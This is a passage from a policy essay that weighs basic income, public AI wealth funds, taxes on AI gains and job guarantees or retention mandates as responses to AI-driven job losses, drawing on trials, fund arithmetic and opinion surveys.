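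The bigger problem with applying the German and American trials to someone who loses her job to AI is that most participants received the cash on top of a wage. A claims handler who loses a wage of 3,000 a month and receives 1,000 in cash is 2,000 a month poorer, and these trials don't show that she would feel better. Bohmann and colleagues think wellbeing rose in their trial partly because recipients kept working.

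### Paying a thousand people and paying everyone

When only a few people receive cash, employers and prices do not have to adjust. If one shop assistant in Dallas cuts her hours, the shop can hire someone outside the trial, but if every low-paid worker there cut their hours by 5%, shops would have to raise wages, open for fewer hours or buy machines. Bernhard and colleagues treat the supply of job offers as fixed in their model because 107 recipients cannot change it in a country of more than 80 million people. They say the effects of a larger scheme are harder to predict.

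*The AI Layoff Trap* finds that a basic income leaves firms' automation unchanged in a model with a fixed wage. If a basic income made people less willing to do dull work and so raised the wages for it, automating that work would become more profitable.

The payments also have to be funded. Donors financed the German trial, so nobody's taxes rose. Paying $12,000 a year to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion, or roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collects. A nurse who received the $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in tax would have the same income as before, but she would keep less of the pay from each extra shift. The trials could not measure how people respond to such a tax increase. Their figures for lost tax revenue, about 4 cents per dollar paid out in the United States and 7.5 cents per euro in Germany, include only the revenue lost because recipients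 worked less.

People may also respond differently to three years of payments than to lifelong ones. In the American trial, recipients searched harder for jobs in the final year, probably because they knew the payments were ending. A permanent payment might lead more people to leave work, or encourage some to take a long course that three years of cash would not cover.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska comes closest to a test of paying everyone. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Permanent Fund. The state can now draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and legislators decide how much of that to pay out as dividends. The fund holds over $89 billion and the 2025 dividend was $1,000, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of a Senate bill. Roughly 600,000 people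 received the dividend, so it cost less than 1% of the fund. Most of the draw went to public services.

Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work, according to Bernhard and colleagues. One explanation is that some people worked less while the money others spent in shops and restaurants created jobs. A trial with scattered recipients would miss the jobs created by spending. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and oil revenue funds it. A basic income many times larger, funded by taxes on the people who receive it, could affect employment differently.

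Norway built a far larger fund without paying a dividend. Since 1996 the government has put its oil and gas income, from taxes and its own stakes in the fields, into a fund that buys shares and bonds abroad. By the end of 2025 it held around $2 trillion, or about $360,000 per resident. The government may use the fund's expected return after inflation, which it puts at 3% a year, in the national budget. If Norway instead divided that 3% among its adults, each would get about $13,000 a year, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere or cut services.

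Both governments had a claim on the oil before anyone pumped it, so they could fill their funds without taking anything from existing shareholders. Private investors already own the AI companies, so a government that wants a stake has to buy it, tax it away or negotiate for it.

### The AI dividend and public stakes in AI companies

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. It would start paying only if AI seriously damaged employment. A policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) calls it "an insurance policy". Bores lists three possible triggers in *AI Is Moving Fast*: a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour force, falling relative pay in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching growth in jobs. The revenue would fund direct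 payments, training and AI oversight.

The published triggers don't include numerical thresholds, and much of the outcome would depend on where those are set. An ageing population also lowers the share of people in the labour force, so a loose threshold could start payments for reasons unrelated to AI. A strict threshold could miss the drop in young people's hiring that payroll data already show in occupations exposed to AI.

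Bores would raise the money in three ways, including a token tax and warrants. The token tax would charge businesses for the amount of AI they use, measured in tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The warrants would give the government the right to buy a company's shares later at a set price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and the set price is $300. If the share reaches $500, the government makes $200 on each warrant, and if it never passes $300, the government makes nothing. The warrants are meant to pay most when AI companies have replaced the most workers. That link could fail if competition kept AI companies' prices low, because the insurers and retailers that dismissed staff would then make most of the money.

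Finally, Bores would limit tax deductions for AI investment that reduces work. He argues that companies can write off AI but pay extra tax for hiring people. Companies can also deduct wages, so the lasting difference is mainly the payroll tax that employers owe on wages but not on software.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would start at once and take much more. AI companies with annual AI sales of at least $200 million would hand over half of their shares in a one-time tax. The fund would pay out 5% of its value a year, partly as cash to the public. Seven commissioners would vote the shares, and Sanders told reporters that they could block decisions likely to cause widespread job losses (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The bill therefore combines job protection with income redistribution.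 These aims could conflict, because stopping companies from selling systems that replace workers would probably reduce the dividend.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes several practical problems with the plan. The tax would reach data centres, computing equipment and robotics, so large parts of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would be half public. Those companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days, according to the bill summary. Current shareholders, including ordinary people's pension funds, would lose half their stake.

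The fund also could not sell shares, so the 5% would have to come from the companies' dividends. Because a company pays the same dividend on every share, the companies could send the fund 5% of the value of its half only by paying out 5% of their entire value, or about $700 billion a year on Sanders's valuation. He acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that the public could regularly sell some of its shares without losing influence, which would solve the cash problem but need a different bill.

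The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but public stakes in AI companies have support well beyond Sanders. President Trump said in June that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, describes a fund that the leading AI companies would pay into. These plans leave open the size of the stakes or contributions, which determines whether they could support anyone.

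Under universal basic capital, each person would own investments directly, instead of receiving payments from a common fund. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned universal capital accounts as one way to support people if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. A later government could not easily cancel these accounts. But some owners would soon have no capital left if they were allowed to sell, and a ban on selling would make the account work much like a dividend. The United States already makes a small deposit of this kind, $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, it would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, and an annual payout of 4% would then be less than $100.

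### How large a fund would have to be

To pay each American adult $12,000 a year from a fund that pays out 4% of its value, the government would need

270 million × $12,000 ÷ 0.04 = $81 trillion

or $300,000 per adult. On 18 June 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* valued half of the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion, which puts the whole at about $14 trillion. The required fund is nearly six times that.

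| Public share of the AI companies | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per adult at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.4 trillion | about $210 |
| 50% | $7 trillion | about $1,040 |
| 100% | $14 trillion | about $2,070 |
| Needed for $12,000 | $81 trillion | $12,000 |

Sanders's figure of just over $1,000 per resident, including children, assumes a 5% payout. His office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. Residents would still receive less, because a 30% fall in prices would eventually cut a $1,000 payment to $700.

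A half-share would reach $81 trillion in about 26 years if the companies' value rose by 10% a year on top of the payouts, ignoring inflation and population growth. Getting there sooner would require extraordinary growth, which some people expect from AI. Without it, a public stake would supplement wages and benefits for the next couple of decades, not replace them.

The same stake would go much further if only some people needed the money. If AI put 5% of adults, or 13.5 million people, out of work for good, paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $162 billion annually, less than the $280 billion a year that a $7 trillion fund paying 4% would yield. But the government would have to decide who qualified, which a universal payment avoids.

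### Taxing the gains when wages shrink

Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and the corporate income tax brings in roughly a tenth. If income shifted from wages to profits, the government could therefore have less money to redistribute just as more people needed it.

The claims handler's case suggests that this depends mostly on whether she works again. Suppose income tax and social contributions take 30% of her 3,000 a month, or 900. After her dismissal, the insurer gains 2,500 a month and pays 625 of it in profit tax, so the state collects 275 less than before and also owes her a benefit. Once she earns more than about 920 a month in a new job, the tax on her wage and the insurer's extra profit together exceeds 900. If she earns 2,400, the state collects 445 more than before her dismissal. Lower pay hurts displaced workers, but government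 revenue is at risk mainly if many people stop working altogether.

The calculation assumes that the insurer keeps its gain as profit. If competitors install the same system and premiums fall, there is little extra profit to tax. The state then collects revenue from the savings only indirectly, when customers spend them on other things.

A token tax would be harder to avoid, but it has a small base because AI is cheap. The insurer pays 500 a month for the system, so a 10% tax raises 50. Replacing the whole 900 would take a tax of 180%. The insurer would still save money at that rate, paying 1,400 instead of 3,000, but firms that use AI to help their staff would pay the tax too, and many would stop using it. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* favours taxing AI firms' profits at a higher rate than other companies' profits, and quotes *The Economist* in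 support of levies on profits above a normal return. In principle such a levy discourages less investment, because a project that earns only a normal return owes nothing, but it also raises nothing until the firms are very profitable.

Multinationals can also shift profits abroad by letting a subsidiary in a low-tax country own their software and charge the rest of the group for using it. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but a deal in January 2026 exempted US-based groups from much of it. Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by still taxing a company that moves if its managers stay in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same. Those rules might work for existing companies, but they would not stop founders from starting new ones abroad.

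Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or own, but they can still tax the firms that use AI. In the example, the local insurer books 2,500 of the monthly gain and the AI supplier receives only 500. If the supplier had little competition and charged 2,400, the insurer would gain only 600, its government would collect 150 instead of 625, and most of the remaining gain would be taxable abroad. For a country that imports its AI, keeping suppliers in competition may protect revenue better than a higher profit tax rate.

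Such a country can also buy shares. Norway's fund already owns shares in the big American technology companies, so Norwegians benefit when those companies do well. But the fund bought them at the market price with oil money. A poorer country with no surplus would have to borrow or raise taxes to do the same, and would lose money if AI shares turned out to be overpriced.

### Paid work compared with the same money

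The Sling objects to both basic income and universal capital because people get dignity and fulfilment from a job as well as pay. It proposes a large federal jobs programme. It would also require profitable companies to pay a year's wages in severance if they announce more than 1,000 layoffs on an earnings call and blame AI. One experiment tested almost directly whether cash is a poor replacement for work.

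Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees cannot legally take formal jobs. They randomly offered some people paid survey work, gave others the same amount in cash without work, and compared both with a control group. Work improved wellbeing, mainly among men, but cash alone did not, even though the weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings. Of the workers, 66% said they were willing to continue without pay.

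The camp is an extreme setting because people there had few other ways to fill a day, whereas a displaced claims handler in a rich country could volunteer, study or look after her grandchildren. The camp result could be consistent with the American cash trial, whose recipients used some of the money to work less. They gave up an hour or two a week, while the refugees had hardly any work at all. A person can value the first twenty hours of work a week for more than the pay and still be glad to drop the last two.

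Evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, where researchers in the 1930s documented the despair that followed the closure of the town's only factory. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year, or close to it. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) randomly chose which of the 62 initial participants would start four months before the others, so they could compare people who had started with people still waiting.

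Everyone who got an offer accepted it. Participants had more structure to their days, more social contact, more recognition and a stronger sense of shared purpose, and these gains largely lasted into later years. Their physical health barely changed. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared from the town, and short-term unemployment did not rise, so the guaranteed jobs do not seem to have displaced ordinary ones.

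The accepted version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026) puts the net cost at 237 euros per participant a month and the rise in participants' income at 102 euros. Earlier drafts reported a more favourable balance. The state therefore spends 135 euros a month more per participant than the participant gains in income, and the case for the programme depends on whether purpose, company and recognition are worth the difference. That seems cheap for effects this large. The net cost is low partly because the state would otherwise have paid most participants unemployment benefit.

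Unlike the study in Bangladesh, the Austrian one had no group that received the same money without a job, so part of the improvement could come from the extra income and security. But an extra 102 euros a month would hardly give someone a daily routine or colleagues. Kasy and Lehner's *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) recommends basic income as a floor for everyone and guaranteed jobs for people who have been unemployed for a long time. That division makes sense on present evidence, but AI could blur it, because healthy, skilled people who are used to working might become long-term unemployed simply because their occupations had disappeared.

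### A job with little to do

These experiments support giving people work, but not necessarily making employers keep people whose work a machine now does. Kasy and Lehner's participants had about eight weeks of individual preparation, then got jobs that the programme had designed to suit them and to be meaningful. A claims handler kept on by an insurer only because the law requires it might spend her days waiting for something to do.

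A worker kept on in an idle post would still have her wage, her colleagues and a reason to get up in the morning. It is less certain that she would keep her colleagues' respect or feel useful. Nobody has run the experiment needed to settle this, which would randomly assign people to useful work, an idle post or the same money at home.

The most favourable evidence for light work comes from the Gulf states, which for decades offered their citizens secure government jobs with high pay and modest workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees do, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a research review. Young people there have often stayed unemployed while waiting for a government job. But these jobs also pay more than private ones, and people compete for them, so holding one is a mark of success. Workers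 who keep their jobs after software has taken over their tasks have the same security but lack that prestige.

Being left idle can also be a punishment. Some Japanese companies that could not easily dismiss employees moved them to rooms with almost no work, apparently hoping they would resign. In 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal found that an employer had harassed a manager, partly by giving him almost nothing to do. The accounts of General Motors' jobs bank record its cost but not how the people in it felt.

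A small amount of real work may be enough to improve mental health. Kamerāde and co-authors (2019) used surveys of more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that those who moved into jobs of up to eight hours a week had better mental health, and that longer hours added little. People who find such jobs may differ from those who don't, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds, it would favour sharing the remaining claims work among more people on shorter hours rather than keeping some of them employed with nothing to do.

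A retention mandate is therefore more likely to preserve the non-financial value of a job if it includes a duty to provide useful work. In the original example, the insurer has a task worth 1,800 a month for the claims handler, which would probably give her most of what she valued about her old job. If the insurer had no useful task for her, a law could still make it pay her, even though it didn't need her work. A public programme like the Austrian one could then look for useful work for her outside the firm, while the insurer went ahead with the AI.

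## Surveys: what voters, workers and economists prefer

When pollsters make Americans choose between new jobs and cash as a response to AI, most choose jobs. Economists favour retraining and mostly oppose a government job guarantee. Neither result is strong evidence of views on retention mandates, because the main polls cover new jobs, not requirements that employers keep workers AI could replace.

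### Slowing AI down

Large majorities of Americans favour caution on AI when asked in general terms. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. In a March Ipsos poll, almost 75% said the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, according to the campaign group Public Citizen (2026). Respondents can agree with all such statements without giving anything up, and most people in the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important to grow the economy.

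Support for restricting AI falls when the question names a specific limit. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the industries already most exposed to AI. Opposition to bans might weaken as AI reaches other industries, though two exceptions are weak evidence for this. Only 6% of these voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

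### Jobs or cash

Three American polls asked about policies on both income and jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) required respondents to choose one approach. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let them select as many of seven ideas as they wanted. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about each policy separately.

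| Poll | People asked | Support for cash | Support for jobs or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 | 17% for direct income support | 54% for creating good-paying jobs |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,000 | 40% for a dividend funded by taxing AI companies and data centres | 37% for free retraining |
| Karger and colleagues, October 2025 to February 2026 | 401 | 48% for a basic income | 57% for a job guarantee |

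Support for cash ranges from 17% to 48%. Much of that gap must come from the format, since the Blue Rose poll makes people who like both jobs and cash choose between them. The wording matters too. Blue Rose described the jobs as "good-paying" but the cash only as enough to meet "basic needs". Verasight specified that AI companies would pay, and its list had no option for creating jobs.

Respondents preferred jobs to cash in both polls that offered the two. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that people preferred a job guarantee to a basic income even when Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where AI and robots do almost all paid work. This fits the experiments in Bangladesh and Austria, where paid work improved wellbeing.

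But Blue Rose's option was that "the government should ensure there are new jobs available" for people who lose theirs to AI, whereas a retention mandate protects the jobs people already have. Under Blue Rose's option, an insurer could dismiss its claims handler, and a public programme could then employ her. A majority for "jobs" is therefore compatible with letting firms automate as they like.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) is the broadest test of specific policies. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, published it in August. The survey measured support for 79 economic policies after people had read short arguments for and against each one, and 61 had more supporters than opponents. Policies on work and training were clearly more popular than taxes, income support or public ownership. Respondents had no "undecided" option,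 so some of these majorities probably include many people without a firm view. Because most of the policies had more supporters than opponents, it is also hard to tell which ones people would give up something to get.

### What economists prefer

Karger and colleagues asked the public and 69 economists about six policies. The retraining policy would give workers displaced by automation credits of up to $25,000 a year for two years, and the basic income would pay every adult $1,000 a month (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The results below come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

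| Policy | Economists in favour | Economists against | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 19.9% | not stated |
| Basic income | 37.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Tax on computing power | not stated | 45.9% | not stated |

Economists and the public differ by about 10 points on basic income but by 43 points on a job guarantee. Economists opposed the guarantee more often than basic income, even though they expected basic income to reduce labour force participation the most, by 2 percentage points. They expected retraining to raise participation by 1 point, or about 2.8 million people, if AI progressed rapidly. That seems optimistic given the mixed record of training under Trade Adjustment Assistance, although retraining credits might work better.

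None of the six policies limits dismissals. The tax on computing power is the closest to a robot tax, but like a token tax, it would also apply to AI that assists workers. An economist could therefore oppose it and still favour a small tax on replacing workers.

Economists are also unsure how large the problem will be. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9% agreed and 25% disagreed. Someone who doubts that mass unemployment is coming has little reason to support a job guarantee, but might change their mind if it arrived. Voters might also change their minds, since The Argument found that they would support a job guarantee or a basic income if AI caused widespread harm.

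### Whether the threat of automation changes minds

In three early experiments, Baobao Zhang found that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it, the Berkman Klein Center (2019) reports. She and Anil Menon later gave people forecasts that placed the arrival of transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or other government help, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

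In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in Spain's workforce in late 2018, asking whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology at work. Among people not first prompted to think about job risks, 66% wanted to speed it up and under 5% wanted to slow it down. The minority who thought technology would hurt their own prospects were more likely to want adoption slowed, but no more likely to want higher unemployment benefits or social spending.

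The wording of the questions may explain part of that difference. Both questions about compensation mentioned higher taxes, while the question about slowing technology mentioned no cost. The same Spanish survey described a company that was about to dismiss nearly all its workers and move production elsewhere, in some versions to a site run by robots. About half of respondents wanted the government to prevent this, even though they were warned of economic costs. People who welcome new technology in general may still object when a company uses it to dismiss its staff.

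According to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, other surveys have found that workers at risk do tend to support compensation, but not necessarily "social investment", which includes training. One of those surveys, *Dealing with Technological Change* (Busemeyer and Tober, 2023), covered 24 OECD countries and made people choose among social policies. Workers who would most like to slow technology down may pick compensation when slowing it is not an option, which would reconcile this finding with the Spanish one. If the finding about training holds for AI, retraining may be less popular with the people who would have to retrain than with everyone else.

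Experiments with current AI suggest that demonstrations can change people's policy views more than forecasts can. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In Britain, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 working-age adults use generative AI. Those who used it liked the technology better, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy. They did not feel more at risk, so fear for their own jobs can't explain the change.

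### How far answers move

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to measure how much a short political statement changes people's answers. Without any statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Both shifts were modest, and a majority favored intervention in each case.

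The effects on specific policies were less predictable. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found in the United States and Germany that the same scientific information about automation moved people's policy demands in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs.

Changing a question's wording can affect answers more than adding an argument. When Blue Rose asked about the "long-term impact" of AI on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Blue Rose also asked people to choose between helping Americans who lose their jobs and letting technology companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". They chose help by 58% to 20%, but few people would choose the second option as worded.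 Blue Rose also tests how well political videos raise support for Democrats, so it has some interest in finding messages that work.

Even people who answer sincerely may not act on their answers. Almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but about 3% signed one. Having to visit another website probably put some of them off. Still, a poll cannot establish that people would accept higher insurance premiums to keep claims handlers in work, or higher taxes to compensate them, unless it states the price, and even then respondents don't have to pay it.

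### Whether governments would keep a promise to redistribute

Workers have a good reason to prefer job protection even if redistribution promises to leave them better off, because a later government can cut the payments after they have given up their jobs. Suppose the state promises the claims handler 1,000 a month for ten years, and after each year there is a 10% chance that it cancels the scheme. On average she would receive about six and a half years of payments, or about 78,000 instead of 120,000. The state would have to offer her about 1,540 a month to make up for that risk.

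A retention mandate strengthens an insurance worker's position while it lasts. An insurer that wants her to leave has to buy her agreement, so she can insist on being paid before she goes. The West Coast dockers sold their work rules this way, and British dockers left with severance.

Governments do cut transfers. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for the state's popular dividend, and the payment fell to $1,022. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022. But Social Security, the US public pension, has lasted since the 1930s, partly because most voters expect to receive it. For the same reason, a payment to everyone would probably have more defenders than one to displaced claims handlers.

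Legislatures can repeal job guarantees as easily as benefits, and Britain did abolish its scheme for dockers. Dockers could at least shut a port before the law changed. Claims handlers whose work AI can do would have little power to strike, so their leverage would come almost entirely from the mandate.

Polls find the distrust that this argument predicts. In a March 2026 Blue Rose poll of 2,716 Americans, only 36% trusted leaders' statements that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone, while 56% did not. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar scepticism about government policy. Economists were also sceptical, giving the retraining programme they favoured only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

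It is less clear that distrust makes people prefer job protection. Gallego and colleagues suggest that worried workers may want to slow technology down because compensation is uncertain, but this is one of several explanations they offer, and they did not test it. People who distrust the government may also doubt that it would enforce a job guarantee. Researchers could test the link better by promising different respondents the same transfer with different chances of cancellation, then asking how much job protection they want.

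### Job holders and job seekers

The opposing argument is that guarantees favour people who already have jobs. For example, an insurer with 100 claims handlers might normally replace the 8 who leave each year. A retention mandate protects the 100, who know what they could lose and can organise and lobby to keep it. If the insurer responds by not hiring, the 8 people it would have recruited can't do the same, because they never learn that they would have been hired. Past agreements on the docks had this effect, leaving newcomers with fewer jobs or worse terms.

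Voters seem concerned about job seekers. In the Blue Rose poll, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer openings because of AI, compared with 56% who were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. But the policy options in polls often leave out job seekers. Blue Rose's job-creation option covered only workers who lose a job because of AI, which excludes graduates who never find one. Verasight's option of easier access to unemployment benefits did include young people who cannot find work, and 36% chose it, almost as many as chose retraining.

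Ramamurti reports that younger and older Americans lean towards a job guarantee over a basic income, while middle-aged people are more evenly split, perhaps because more of them already have jobs. A retention mandate might divide the age groups differently, because it protects current jobs, whereas a public guarantee helps people who are out of work.
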